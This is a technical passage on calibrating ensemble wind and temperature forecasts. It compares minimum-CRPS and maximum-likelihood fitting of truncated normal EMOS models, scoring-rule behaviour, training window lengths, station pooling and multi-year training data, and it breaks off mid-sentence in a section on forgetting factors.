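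Just above the threshold the penalty is only between 0.6 and 2.5, but this outweighs the reduction of about 0.06 in the summed score that would come from moving from the third row to the exponential limit. A drawback of the rule is that the loss jumps at the threshold, while BFGS assumes a smooth function. The value of 50 also depends on the unit, because a and γ nearly double when the wind speed is in knots.

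A forecaster can also exclude the region. In Baran and Baran's neural network version of the truncated normal model, the location is the exponential of a network output, so it is always positive. No forecast can then be more skewed than the first row of the table, which is half of a normal curve centred at zero. This makes the fit poorer at sites where near-calm days are common and the true distribution is closer to exponential.

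## Why minimise the CRPS rather than maximise the likelihood?

Outside meteorology, the standard way to fit a distribution is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the training data most probable. If the assumed family of distributions is right, maximum likelihood needs fewer training days than minimising the CRPS for the same precision. Minimising the CRPS helps when the family is wrong, because a few large errors distort the fit less, but it fits the tails less well. A better family removes most of the difference between the two methods.

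### The log score and M-estimators

The log score of a forecast with density f is −log f(y), so it is low when the forecast put a high density at the observed value. For the truncated normal distribution, with z = (y − μ)/σ,

log score = log σ + z²/2 + log Φ(μ/σ) + ½ log(2π)

If the training days are independent, their likelihood is the product of the densities at the observed values. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the mean log score.

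The invented forecast with μ = 3 and σ = 2 shows how differently the two scores treat a bad miss:

| Observed wind (m/s) | Log score | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 17 | 26.0 | 12.7 |

Far from the centre of a normal forecast distribution, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, and the log score in proportion to its square. This difference is due to the normal distribution's thin tails as much as to the log score itself. Bolin and Wallin (2019) point out in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that both scores grow linearly for a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential.

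The log score is also infinite if the forecast gave the outcome a density of zero. A single reading of exactly zero, perhaps from a frozen anemometer, therefore rules out a maximum likelihood fit of a log-normal distribution, while the CRPS stays finite. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, summarise an old dispute about this property. Its defenders think it makes forecasters consider every possible event, however unlikely, while its critics object that forecasters must invent tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite score.

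Both methods are M-estimators, which minimise or maximise an average over the data. Gneiting and Raftery recommend choosing a strictly proper score that suits the problem and optimising it, and they treat maximum likelihood as the special case that uses the log score. Yuen and Stoev (2013), in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, prove that minimum CRPS estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true parameters as the sample grows. The proof requires some regularity conditions, different distributions for different parameter values, and independent observations from a single distribution. Daily weather does not meet the last condition, so the result supports using minimum CRPS estimation for EMOS but does not guarantee consistency there.

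Maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation are consistent under similar conditions, so with enough data and the right family they give nearly the same estimates. They can differ in how much the estimates vary in small samples, and in which distribution they select from the family when the family is wrong.

### The price when the model is right

Yuen and Stoev also give the scatter of the estimates in large samples. For a single parameter, the formula is

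variance ≈ J / (n · H²)

where J is the mean square of the slope of the score at the true parameter value, H is the mean curvature there, and n is the number of observations. Noisy slopes make the estimate scatter more, and a sharply curved minimum makes it scatter less.

For a normal distribution, the slope of the CRPS with respect to μ is 1 − 2Φ(z). When the forecast is right, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so J = 1/3. The curvature is 2φ(z)/σ, which averages 1/(σ√π). The variance of the estimated μ is therefore

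(1/3) · πσ²/n = 1.047 σ²/n

For the mean of a normal distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean, with variance σ²/n. Minimising the CRPS gives an estimate with variance πσ²/(3n) in large samples, so its efficiency relative to maximum likelihood is 3/π, or 95.5%.

For the scale, the derivative of the CRPS with respect to σ is 2φ(z) − 1/√π. Its mean square is J = 4[1/(2π√3) − 1/(4π)] = 0.0492, and the mean curvature is H = 1/(2σ√π). The estimate therefore has variance J/(nH²) = 0.619 σ²/n, against 0.5 σ²/n for maximum likelihood, an efficiency of 81%. Minimising the CRPS takes about 24% more days to estimate the scale as precisely as maximum likelihood does, for example 50 days instead of 40.

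Minimising the CRPS gives a slightly less precise estimate of the scale than maximising the likelihood. With 40 independent days, the standard error of the estimated scale is 12.4% of σ under the CRPS and 11.2% under maximum likelihood. Either way, most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 days.

The loss of precision can be larger in other models. Yuen and Stoev simulated a five-dimensional distribution for extremes, using a multivariate version of the score. Over 500 repetitions with samples of 100 or 1,000, the standard deviations of the CRPS estimates were 1.6 to 1.9 times those of maximum likelihood. They recommend the CRPS mainly for models whose likelihood is too hard to compute, and the truncated normal distribution is not one of them.

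### How far one day can move the fit

Dividing the slope by the mean curvature gives the shift in each estimate from adding one day. The table lists these shifts in units of σ/n, for a large sample from a normal distribution and an added day whose outcome is z standard deviations above the centre.

| z | Shift in μ, likelihood | Shift in μ, CRPS | Shift in σ, likelihood | Shift in σ, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
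| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Under the CRPS, the shift never exceeds 1.8 for the location and 2.0 for the scale, whereas under maximum likelihood it has no limit. The two methods respond similarly to ordinary days, but their responses diverge beyond about two standard deviations.

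With a sliding window, minimising the CRPS gives steadier forecasts than maximising the likelihood because it is less sensitive to outliers. If the ensemble misses a storm on one of the 40 training days and the error is five standard deviations, maximum likelihood raises σ by about 26%, while minimising the CRPS raises it by about 5%. The increase lasts until that day leaves the window 40 days later, when σ drops back overnight.

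The limit applies to surprising outcomes but not to unusual predictors. A day with an extreme ensemble mean can still change b substantially under either method, because the gradient of that day's score with respect to b includes the ensemble mean as a factor.

A sample of five wind speeds shows the effect at its most extreme. The fits use an untruncated normal distribution with no predictors:

| Training data (m/s) | Likelihood μ | Likelihood σ | CRPS μ | CRPS σ |
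|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 18 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 30 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Replacing 18 with 30 changes the CRPS fit by less than 0.01, because both values are so far out that the slopes have levelled off. Adding the outlier of 18 to the sample still more than doubles the fitted σ.

If a faulty instrument recorded the 18, the CRPS fit is clearly better. If the 18 came from a real storm, the CRPS fit has a drawback, because it gives winds above 12 metres per second a probability of only 3%, although they occurred on one day in five. Maximum likelihood gives them 22%, but it gives only 21% to winds between 4 and 7 metres per second, where four of the five observations fell. The CRPS fit gives that range 38%. No normal distribution can describe both the four ordinary days and the storm well.

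Wessel and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained truncated normal models for British wind speeds on a threshold-weighted CRPS, which puts more weight on high thresholds inside the integral. Forecasts of extreme winds improved, but those of ordinary winds got worse. The score is proper, so this trade-off comes from the limits of the model. To soften it, they propose a training score that also gives weight to ordinary winds, or a weighted average of two forecast distributions.

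### Too narrow or too wide

The two scores also differ in how they rank forecasts with the wrong spread. If the truth is a standard normal distribution and the forecast has the right centre, the expected scores rise above their minimum by these amounts:

| Forecast standard deviation | Added log score | Added CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.807 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 |

The log score penalises halving the spread about two and a half times as much as doubling it, whereas the CRPS penalises doubling it exactly twice as much as halving it.

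Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS has this asymmetry for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. Forecasting F when the truth is G raises the expected CRPS by ∫(F − G)² dt, which stays the same if F and G are swapped. Forecasting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore adds the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. Halving both spreads in the second case gives a forecast of ½ for a truth of 1, and it halves the integral because the thresholds span half the distance. So forecasting twice the true spread adds twice the penalty of forecasting half of it.

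Whether the log score penalises overestimating the scale more or less than underestimating it depends on the distribution family. Buchweitz and colleagues find that it penalises overestimation less for normal, exponential, Laplace and Weibull distributions, among others, and more for the inverse gamma distribution. For the Cauchy distribution, the penalty is symmetric.

These asymmetries do not bias a fit when the model is right, because the true distribution minimises both expected scores. They matter when the model cannot match the true distribution. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on half the days and 2 on the others, but the forecaster cannot tell the two kinds of day apart and issues the same normal distribution every day. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 1.58, and the CRPS gives 1.46.

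| Nominal coverage of the interval | Actual coverage, likelihood | Actual coverage, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| 66.7% | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

The CRPS fit comes closer to the nominal coverage in the middle of the distribution (the 66.7% interval), and the likelihood fit comes closer in the tails (the 90% interval). The choice of interval therefore affects which method looks better.

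The choice of score can also change which forecaster wins a competition. Buchweitz and colleagues re-ranked forecasters of Covid-19 deaths from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and of retail sales from the M5 competition. Those with relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, and those with narrow forecasts ranked at least as high under the CRPS. One Covid-19 forecaster ranked sixth by the log score and second by the CRPS.

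### The 2005 comparison

In their 2005 study, Gneiting and colleagues also fitted the EMOS model by maximum likelihood, on the same 40-day windows. The results for the 39 test days were:

| Variable and method | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Mean width | Mean CRPS | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Pressure, CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 | 2.326 |
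| Temperature, likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| Temperature, CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 | 2.487 |

Gneiting and colleagues concluded that the CRPS fits were clearly better because they were sharper and better calibrated. They added that, as a rule of thumb, maximum likelihood tends to give forecasts that are too wide. The temperature intervals were 8% narrower under the CRPS, and their coverage was much closer to two-thirds. However, the mean CRPS improved by only 0.6% for temperature and by less than 0.1% for pressure.

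The CRPS fits also had a slightly better log score on the test data, although maximum likelihood minimises that score on the training data. This may be because errors differed between the training and test periods, and the CRPS fits, which are less sensitive to large errors, generalised better. Sampling error in the coefficients is probably not the main reason, since each temperature fit used roughly 22,000 observations from 40 days.

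The temperature figures closely resemble those from the invented example with two kinds of days, where the 66.7% interval covered 71.5% of outcomes under maximum likelihood and 68.1% under CRPS, and the CRPS interval was also 8% narrower. The resemblance shows that a wrong distribution is enough to produce a result like the 2005 one, but it does not prove that unmodelled changes in spread caused it. If they did, the comparison at the 66.7% level would not have shown that the CRPS fit was worse in the tails.

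### The 2018 reply

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) argued in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* that if minimising the CRPS and maximising the likelihood give noticeably different coefficients, the assumed distribution is probably wrong.

They used temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for 11 stations in central Europe from 2011 to 2016, at lead times of 6 to 96 hours. This gave 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations, and they ran a separate regression for each station and lead time, 311 in all. They fitted three distributions by both methods: the normal, the logistic, which has somewhat heavier tails, and Student's t, whose degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. Instead of using a sliding window, they included terms for the time of year in the regressions and used tenfold cross-validation, fitting on nine-tenths of the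 data and testing on the rest.

At one Alpine station, the normal forecasts showed both faults. Maximum likelihood gave wide forecasts and a PIT histogram with a hump in the middle. Minimising the CRPS gave sharper forecasts at every lead time and a smaller hump, but higher peaks near both ends. At some lead times, the 90% intervals from maximum likelihood contained too many observations, and those from minimising the CRPS contained too few. With Student's t, the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts, and the PIT histograms at 24 hours were almost flat.

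Over all stations and lead times, changing the distribution made a consistent difference. The table gives the share of the 311 regressions in which a heavier-tailed distribution improved on the normal distribution fitted by the same method:

| Distribution and method | Better CRPS | Better log score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Logistic, CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Student's t, likelihood | 86% | 97% |
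| Student's t, CRPS | 80% | 93% |

Switching to heavier tails improved the CRPS more often for maximum likelihood fits than for CRPS fits, as one would expect if the wrong tails had harmed the maximum likelihood fits more. Each method generally did better on the score it optimised. But heavier tails were not always better. At 18 hours, the logistic distribution was almost perfectly calibrated over all stations, while too few observations fell in the tails of Student's t.

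Gebetsberger and colleagues then simulated 5,000 forecasts and observations with logistic errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted the correct family, both methods recovered the true coefficients on average, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less, in line with theory. When they fitted a normal distribution instead, the two methods gave similar locations, but maximum likelihood gave wider forecasts. The faults in the PIT histograms remained even with 50,000 cases.

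Fitting a normal distribution to unlimited logistic data gives a standard deviation of 1.81 times the logistic scale under maximum likelihood and 1.70 times under the CRPS. The 90% interval then covers 90.4% of outcomes under maximum likelihood and 88.5% under the CRPS, and the 50% interval covers 54.5% and 51.8%, respectively. The CRPS fit again has better coverage in the middle and worse coverage in the tails.

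The study recommends looking for a better distribution when the two fits disagree or when the PIT histogram shows problems in the tails, but it does not favour either method. Using a better distribution also weakens the main argument for the CRPS. With Student's t, the log score grows only logarithmically for very large errors, more slowly than the CRPS, so outliers no longer have an outsized influence on the maximum likelihood fit.

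The evidence for wind speed is indirect, because the study covered only temperature and symmetric distributions. The same check is easy to run for a truncated normal model, since the crch package can fit it by either method. If σ is clearly larger under maximum likelihood, a family with a heavier upper tail is worth trying. In a short window, one missed storm can also produce this gap, so the comparison is more informative over many windows.

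### Uncertain days weigh more

So far, the width of the forecast has been the same from day to day. When it varies, the two scores also give different weights to different days. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, small errors in the forecast add approximately these amounts to the expected scores:

| Error in the forecast | Added log score | Added CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Centre off by δ | δ²/(2σ²) | 0.28 δ²/σ |
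| Scale off by a fraction ε | ε² | 0.14 σε² |

A 10% error in the scale adds about 0.01 to the log score whatever the value of σ, but it adds four times as much to the CRPS on a day with σ = 4 as on a day with σ = 1. An error of half a metre per second in the centre adds less to both scores on more uncertain days. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 4 divides the added log score by 16 but the added CRPS by only 4.

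Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error of a given size in units of σ gets the same penalty whatever σ is. They show that the log score has this property, and that the CRPS penalty is proportional to σ. If two models are compared by the CRPS on two variables with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the model that predicts the more uncertain variable better will probably win, even if it is much worse on the other.

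In a regional fit, the same weighting changes the coefficients. Suppose that half the observations come from sheltered stations with σ = 1, where the correct intercept is 0, and half from exposed stations with σ = 3, where it is 1. With both scales known, the common intercept is 0.1 under maximum likelihood, 0.25 under the CRPS and 0.5 under ordinary least squares, so the CRPS gives the exposed stations more influence than maximum likelihood does, but less than least squares does.

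Even when the model is right, the weighting reduces precision somewhat. If half the days have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3, the efficiency of the CRPS falls from 95.5% to 76% for the intercept, and from 81% to 65% for a factor that multiplies every day's scale. Bolin and Wallin found a related effect in 500 simulated series of 600 steps each, whose volatility changed over time. The correct model got a better mean score than one with the wrong scale considerably less often under the CRPS than under the log score.

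This dependence on scale can be desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where removing the dependence would put too much weight on people in small counties. Similarly, a grid manager whose costs depend on wind speed errors in metres per second may want uncertain days to count for more.

For other cases, they propose the scaled CRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

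E|X − y| / E|X − X'| + ½ log E|X − X'|

The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the spread of the forecast, and the second stops the forecaster from lowering the score by widening the forecast without limit. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, it is locally scale invariant, and it needs only the two averages that make up the CRPS. In the simulated series, it did almost exactly as well as the log score.

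The scaled CRPS is less robust than the CRPS as a training loss. In the normal model, an extra day with an error of five standard deviations raises the estimated scale by about 5.2σ/n under the scaled CRPS, compared with 2σ/n under the CRPS and 12σ/n under maximum likelihood.

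## How long should the training window be, and what should it contain?

A short window gives noisy coefficients because a few unusual days can change the fit substantially, while a long window gives outdated ones because a weather model's errors change with the seasons and with every upgrade. The best length depends on how large the daily errors are and how fast the best coefficients change. In most experiments, a wide range of lengths works almost equally well.

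### Noise against drift

Suppose the forecaster estimates only the bias of the wind forecast, by averaging the errors of the last n days. Each day's error is the true bias on that day plus random scatter with variance v. The bias changes every day by a random amount with variance q.

Averaging over n days reduces the scatter to v/n. The drift works the other way. The bias i days ago differs from today's by an amount with variance qi, and the differences for neighbouring days overlap, since they share most of the same daily changes. Summing over all pairs of days gives the average difference a variance of q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n), or roughly qn/3. Hence

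expected squared error of the estimated bias ≈ v/n + qn/3

This is lowest at n = √(3v/q), where the two terms are equal. If a typical daily error is 2 metres per second (v = 4) and the bias typically moves by 0.1 metres per second a day (q = 0.01), the best window is 35 days.

| Window (days) | Noise, v/n | Drift, qn/3 | Total | Rise in mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.033 | 0.433 | 5.3% |
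| 17 | 0.235 | 0.057 | 0.292 | 3.6% |
| 35 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.231 | 2.8% |
| 70 | 0.057 | 0.233 | 0.290 | 3.6% |
| 140 | 0.029 | 0.467 | 0.495 | 6.0% |

The last column compares the forecaster with one who knows the bias exactly, for normal forecasts of the right width. Doubling or halving the best window raises the squared error of the estimated bias by 25% but the mean CRPS by less than 1%, because the scatter of the weather is much larger than the error in the bias. Telling a 35-day window from a 70-day one therefore takes a lot of test data.

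Under the formula, the best window is longer when daily errors are larger. If the errors double, v quadruples and the best window doubles to 69 days. Errors grow with lead time, so forecasts for next week should generally need more training days than forecasts for tomorrow.

### The lag before a forecast can be used for training

A forecast can enter the training set only once its outcome is known, so the newest training case is always at least one lead time old. This delay was two days in the 2005 study by Gneiting and colleagues. It matters more at long lead times. Kocsis and Baran trained wind speed forecasts up to 15 days ahead on 60-day windows, using data that began on 1 July 2025. The first 60 forecasts for day 15 were issued from 1 July to 29 August, and the last of their outcomes arrived on 13 September. The test period ran from that day to 30 November, covering 79 of the 153 days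 in the data.

In the small model, each extra day of lead time adds about q to the squared error. Increasing the lead time from one day to 15 adds 0.14, more than the noise of a 35-day window. Changing the window length n cannot remove this error, because the latest two weeks of drift are not in the data.

The lag also delays the response to an upgrade. ECMWF upgraded both its physical and its machine-learning ensemble on 12 May 2026. At a lead time of 15 days, the new version's first forecast could not be compared with an outcome until 27 May, and a 60-day window would not have consisted entirely of new forecasts until 25 July.

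### Experiments with the length

In their 39-day test, Gneiting and colleagues compared windows of 19 to 62 days for sea level pressure. The errors, the mean CRPS and the log score all fell steeply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about constant up to 45 days, and then rose slowly but steadily. They thought seasonal changes in the model's biases probably caused the rise. They chose 40 days, which also worked well for temperature, and cautioned that other variables, regions and lead times might need different lengths.

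The test days all fell between 24 April and 30 June of one year, so the experiment provides little evidence about autumn or winter. The ensemble did not run every day, so 40 training days could span about 75 calendar days. Noise depends on the number of usable days, while drift depends on how much calendar time they span, so a daily ensemble might have favoured a window with somewhat more training days.

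Windows shorter than 30 days also gave underdispersed forecasts, while windows of 30 to 60 days had close to the right coverage. Ordinary regression has the same problem. With p location coefficients, n independent training days and error variance v, the average squared error is about v(1 − p/n) on the training days, because the coefficients were fitted to those days, and about v(1 + p/n) on a new day. Intervals whose width is based on the training errors are therefore too narrow. With two coefficients, a nominal 90% interval covers about 85% of new outcomes after 20 training days, 87% after 40 and 88% after 60. The pressure equation had six location coefficients, which makes the effect stronger, although pooling many stations weakens it.

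*Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (2012) extended EMOS to wind vectors, which give the east-west and north-south components of the wind, and tuned the training window on 2007 data from the Pacific Northwest. With one set of coefficients for all stations, the scores differed by less than half a percent between windows of 25 and 60 days. The study settled on 30 days for that version and 40 days for separate fits at each station, but found that anything from 20 to 80 days worked well.

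For wind speed in Germany, Scheuerer and Möller expected to need longer windows than the 20 to 30 days typical for temperature. Scatterplots had shown them that the errors of wind forecasts differ more between places than between seasons. They tested six lengths on all of 2012. These are the mean scores of the truncated normal forecasts for noon:

| Window (days) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
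| Mean CRPS (m/s) | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.679 |

Across all three times of day and all three distributions tested, the best training window was around 70 days long. Most of the gain from lengthening the window came before it reached 50 days.

The gain is close to what the reduction in estimation noise alone would produce. In a normal model with an intercept, a slope and a constant width, the formulas of the previous section imply that minimum CRPS estimation on n independent days raises the expected CRPS by a fraction of about 1.2/n. That is 4.0% for 30 days and 1.5% for 80, so the longer window should score about 2.4% better. Scheuerer and Möller's simplified model, which has exactly these three coefficients, improved by 2.0%, from 0.697 to 0.683. By the same rule, a forecaster with a 60-day window and stable conditions can gain at most about 2% from more data.

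Baran and Lakatos (2024), in *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models*, compared windows of 30, 60 and 90 days for ECMWF wind speed forecasts over a three-year test period. The length made very little difference overall, and 60 days was best. Kocsis and Baran also used 60 days. They tried shorter windows, but with 30 days the fits became unstable at lead times beyond 10 days. At those lead times the ensemble carries little information about the day's wind, and the four coefficients are estimated from only 30 observations, so a single storm has more influence and can more easily trigger the runaway coefficients described earlier.

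### Windows of a year or more

None of these experiments tested windows longer than 90 days. Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2014), in *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, fitted EMOS separately to each of a set of stations around the world, using ECMWF forecasts of temperature, precipitation and wind speed from January 2002 to March 2014. According to Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, the best windows in that study were 365 to 1,816 days long, or about one to five years.

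This seems to contradict the finding that scores decline after 45 days, but both can be true if the drift is mostly seasonal. Suppose the bias follows a cosine wave over the year instead of wandering at random. A window of a few weeks tracks the wave with a delay. A window of half a year is badly out of step, since in spring it reflects the winter. A window of exactly one year averages the wave away and leaves the forecaster with the correct annual mean. With v = 4 as before, the squared error of the estimated bias, averaged over the year, is:

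| Window | Seasonal swing of ±1 m/s | Seasonal swing of ±0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 0.159 | 0.118 |
| 70 days | 0.225 | 0.072 |
| 180 days | 0.717 | 0.085 |
| 365 days | 0.511 | 0.056 |
| 5 years | 0.502 | 0.047 |

The training window should be a few weeks long if the seasonal swing is large, but whole years are better if it is small. With a small swing, a 180-day window gives a larger error than either a 70-day or a 365-day window, so an experiment that stops at 90 days would not show this later rise and fall in error.

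Such long windows require years of forecasts from a reasonably stable model, which few forecasters have. One remedy is to produce "reforecasts" by rerunning today's model on past dates. Gneiting and colleagues called this attractive in 2005, but said that in many cases it required too much computation.

### One station, all stations or similar stations

Pooling stations also provides more training data. Local training uses only the station's own history, which gives one training case a day. Regional training fits a single set of coefficients to the data from all stations. It needs far fewer days, but it cannot correct errors specific to one station.

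Such errors can be large. The model grid does not resolve the peak of the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, and Scheuerer and Möller show that the forecasts there are consistently too low. Coefficients that suit the average German station do not remove most of this bias. In their 2010 paper, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting compared both kinds of training for wind speed and found local training better.

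Semi-local training is a compromise in which each station shares training data only with similar stations. Lerch and Baran developed two versions for a case where local training was impossible. Their ensemble covered 1,738 stations in Europe and North Africa and had 12 groups of exchangeable members, so the truncated normal model had 15 coefficients. The whole record was 161 days long.

The distance-based version gives each station the training data of its L most similar stations. Lerch and Baran measured similarity once, on the first part of the record, because recomputing the distances between about 1.5 million pairs of stations every day would have taken too long. The other version sorts the stations into clusters and trains regionally within each cluster. Both improved significantly on regional and local training.

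To form the clusters, the forecaster describes each station by a list of numbers, usually 12 quantiles of the wind speeds observed there during the training window and 12 quantiles of the errors of the ensemble mean. The k-means algorithm then groups stations with similar lists. It assigns each station to the nearest of k cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its stations, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In their 2025 study of dual-resolution forecasts, Baran and Lakatos re-formed the clusters for every forecast date, so a station could change groups as its errors changed.

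How much pooling helps depends on the window. Suppose 25 similar stations share their data, the daily errors at any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, and v is 4 at each. The variance of the pooled average over n days is

v · (1 + 24 × 0.2) / (25n) = 0.23 v/n

so pooling removes 77% of the noise, as if the window were more than four times as long. (With independent errors it would be 25 times as long.) The price is that the stations' true biases differ, and each station gets the average one. With a 30-day window, pooling pays if the biases vary between stations with a standard deviation below 0.32 metres per second. With 90 days, the limit is 0.18. When v is larger, as at longer lead times, the limits rise.

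The 2024 study by Baran and Lakatos fits this closely. They used 506 stations in Europe, Asia and Australia for training and sorted them into 20 clusters, or about 25 stations each. Local and semi-local training compared as follows at lead times of one to ten days:

| Window | Lead times at which semi-local training had the lower CRPS |
|---|---|
| 30 days | After day 3 |
| 60 days | After day 7 |
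| 90 days | None |

Regional training was significantly worse than every semi-local version at all lead times.

Models with many coefficients need pooling most. Kocsis and Baran trained their four-coefficient EMOS model locally. They also fitted a quantile regression that estimates 50 quantiles of wind speed separately, using flexible curves for each. For that model, they pooled data within 100 clusters of their 9,246 stations, after trying between 20 and 500.

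Pooling also makes forecasts possible where there are no observations. Baran and Lakatos held back 168 stations, described each station only by its recent ensemble forecasts, which exist everywhere, and gave each held-back station the coefficients of the most similar cluster. The CRPS was 2.3% to 6% lower than with regional coefficients. The local version of this method, which copies the coefficients of the most similar station, gave the worst results of all the corrected forecasts. Assigning stations to the geographically nearest cluster also worked less well than comparing their forecasts.

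### Adding earlier years

A forecaster with several years of data does not have to choose between the season and the sample size, because the same weeks of earlier years come from the right season. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared four ways of training on temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble:

- The plain window used the latest 40 days and ran the optimiser until it converged.
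- The regularised window used the same 40 days, but the optimiser started from yesterday's coefficients and took a single step.
- The extended window added, for up to four earlier years, the 81 days centred on the same calendar date. This gives up to 364 training days instead of 40.
- The smooth model used four full years and let the coefficients change gradually over the year.

In the smooth model, the intercept and the slope of both equations are smooth periodic functions of the day of the year:

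μ = β₀ + f₀(day) + (β₁ + f₁(day)) · x̄

log σ = γ₀ + g₀(day) + (γ₁ + g₁(day)) · S

The functions f₀, f₁, g₀ and g₁ are continuous from the end of one year to the start of the next. The forecaster fits this model once and uses it for the whole test period, but refits the other three every day.

Lang and colleagues chose 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in the plains, in the foreland of the Alps and in the mountains. They fitted every station separately, for six lead times from 12 to 72 hours. The data ran from March 2010 to March 2019. On 8 March 2016 ECMWF had refined the model's horizontal grid, which changes the height of the terrain in the model and hence probably its temperature bias. The study therefore had three test periods:

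| Test period | Multi-year training data |
|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2016 | Old model version only |
| March 2016 to March 2018 | Old version only at the start; the extended window gradually took in the new one |
| March 2018 to March 2019 | Both versions |

The plain window gave unstable coefficients. At Innsbruck they jumped sharply from week to week and differed clearly between the two test years, especially the scale coefficients. At Hamburg, where the raw forecasts need little correction all year, they still fluctuated without a clear seasonal pattern. The extended window and the smooth model gave similar, steady coefficient curves. With the regularised window, some coefficients were steadier than with the plain one, but others moved in steps and adapted slowly in spring and autumn.

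Overall, the extended window and the smooth model improved the CRPS of the plain window by about 3% to 5% in the median. In the first period they improved it most in the mountains. In the second period, right after the upgrade, they kept their advantage in the plains and the foreland but lost it at the mountain stations. In the last period they outperformed the plain window everywhere again. The regularised window improved little on the plain window in the plains and foreland, and it was worse in the mountains in all three periods.

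A gain of this size is plausible. In a stable climate, the noise from estimating four coefficients on 40 independent days raises the CRPS by about 3%. Errors on consecutive days are often correlated, so 40 consecutive days contain less information than 40 independent ones.

The small model from the start of this section gives a rough idea of why data from an outdated model helped. If v is 4, the noise in the estimated bias has variance 0.100 with 40 days of new data and 0.011 with 364 days. Directly after the upgrade, when nearly all the multi-year data are old, they give the better estimate if the upgrade shifted the bias by less than 0.3 degrees. Two years later only about 45% of the extended window is old, and the limit is near 0.7 degrees. In flat country a finer grid hardly changes the terrain, so the shift was probably small. In the mountains it was probably larger than the initial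 limit.

The smooth model had the most variable scores after the upgrade, particularly in the mountains. This is the drawback of fitting only once, because in the second period the model went two years without being trained on any forecasts from the new version. Lang and colleagues note that other upgrades or ensembles might give different results. They consider the plain window good enough if less than a year of data is available, and the multi-year methods better otherwise.

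The study fitted all four versions by maximum likelihood, which reacts more strongly to a single very poor forecast than minimum CRPS estimation does. The plain window may therefore have looked somewhat worse than it would have under minimum CRPS estimation. The study also did not cover wind speed. Wind errors appear to depend less on the season than temperature errors, which would make the seasonal terms less useful for wind but old data more useful.

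*Supplement of Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) repeats the comparison for a very different variable, daily precipitation, using a normal distribution censored at zero. It doubles the window to 80 days because a station can go for weeks without rain. The coefficients of both short-window methods again fluctuated strongly, and the two multi-year methods again had the best scores.

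The single optimiser step performed poorly, but Lang and colleagues used it without tuning, so their result does not settle whether the idea is sound. Michael Scheuerer introduced it in 2014 for precipitation forecasts fitted by minimising the CRPS, where it gave better results than running the optimiser to the end. He warned that one step may not be the right amount, and that the coefficients can be wrong if their starting values are poor or their true values change quickly.

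### Fixed archives

Some forecasters use a fixed training period instead of a sliding window. In *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, Chen, Janke and colleagues (2024) fitted truncated normal EMOS models for 48-hour wind speed forecasts at 198 German stations by minimising the CRPS. They estimated one set of coefficients per station from all data from 2007 to 2014 and used it unchanged for 2016. They note that weather services commonly work this way, and cite the comparison by Lang and colleagues as evidence that a long archive often helps more than adapting quickly.

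That comparison supports their choice only in part, because both of its multi-year methods let the coefficients vary with the season, while the coefficients of Chen and colleagues' EMOS models stay the same all year. Whether this makes the forecasts worse depends on the size of the seasonal swing, as in the table above. Their neural network for the same task avoids the problem by taking the day of the year as an input. It also trains on all stations together but can treat each one differently, because it learns a short list of numbers for each station along with its other parameters.

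### Forgetting gradually

A sliding window gives a day full weight until it is n days old and no weight afterwards. A forecaster can instead multiply the weight by 1 − γ each day, where γ is the forgetting factor. With γ = 0.05, yesterday's weight is 95% of today's, and a day two weeks ago counts about half as much as today.

In the small model with the wandering bias, the update is a single line:

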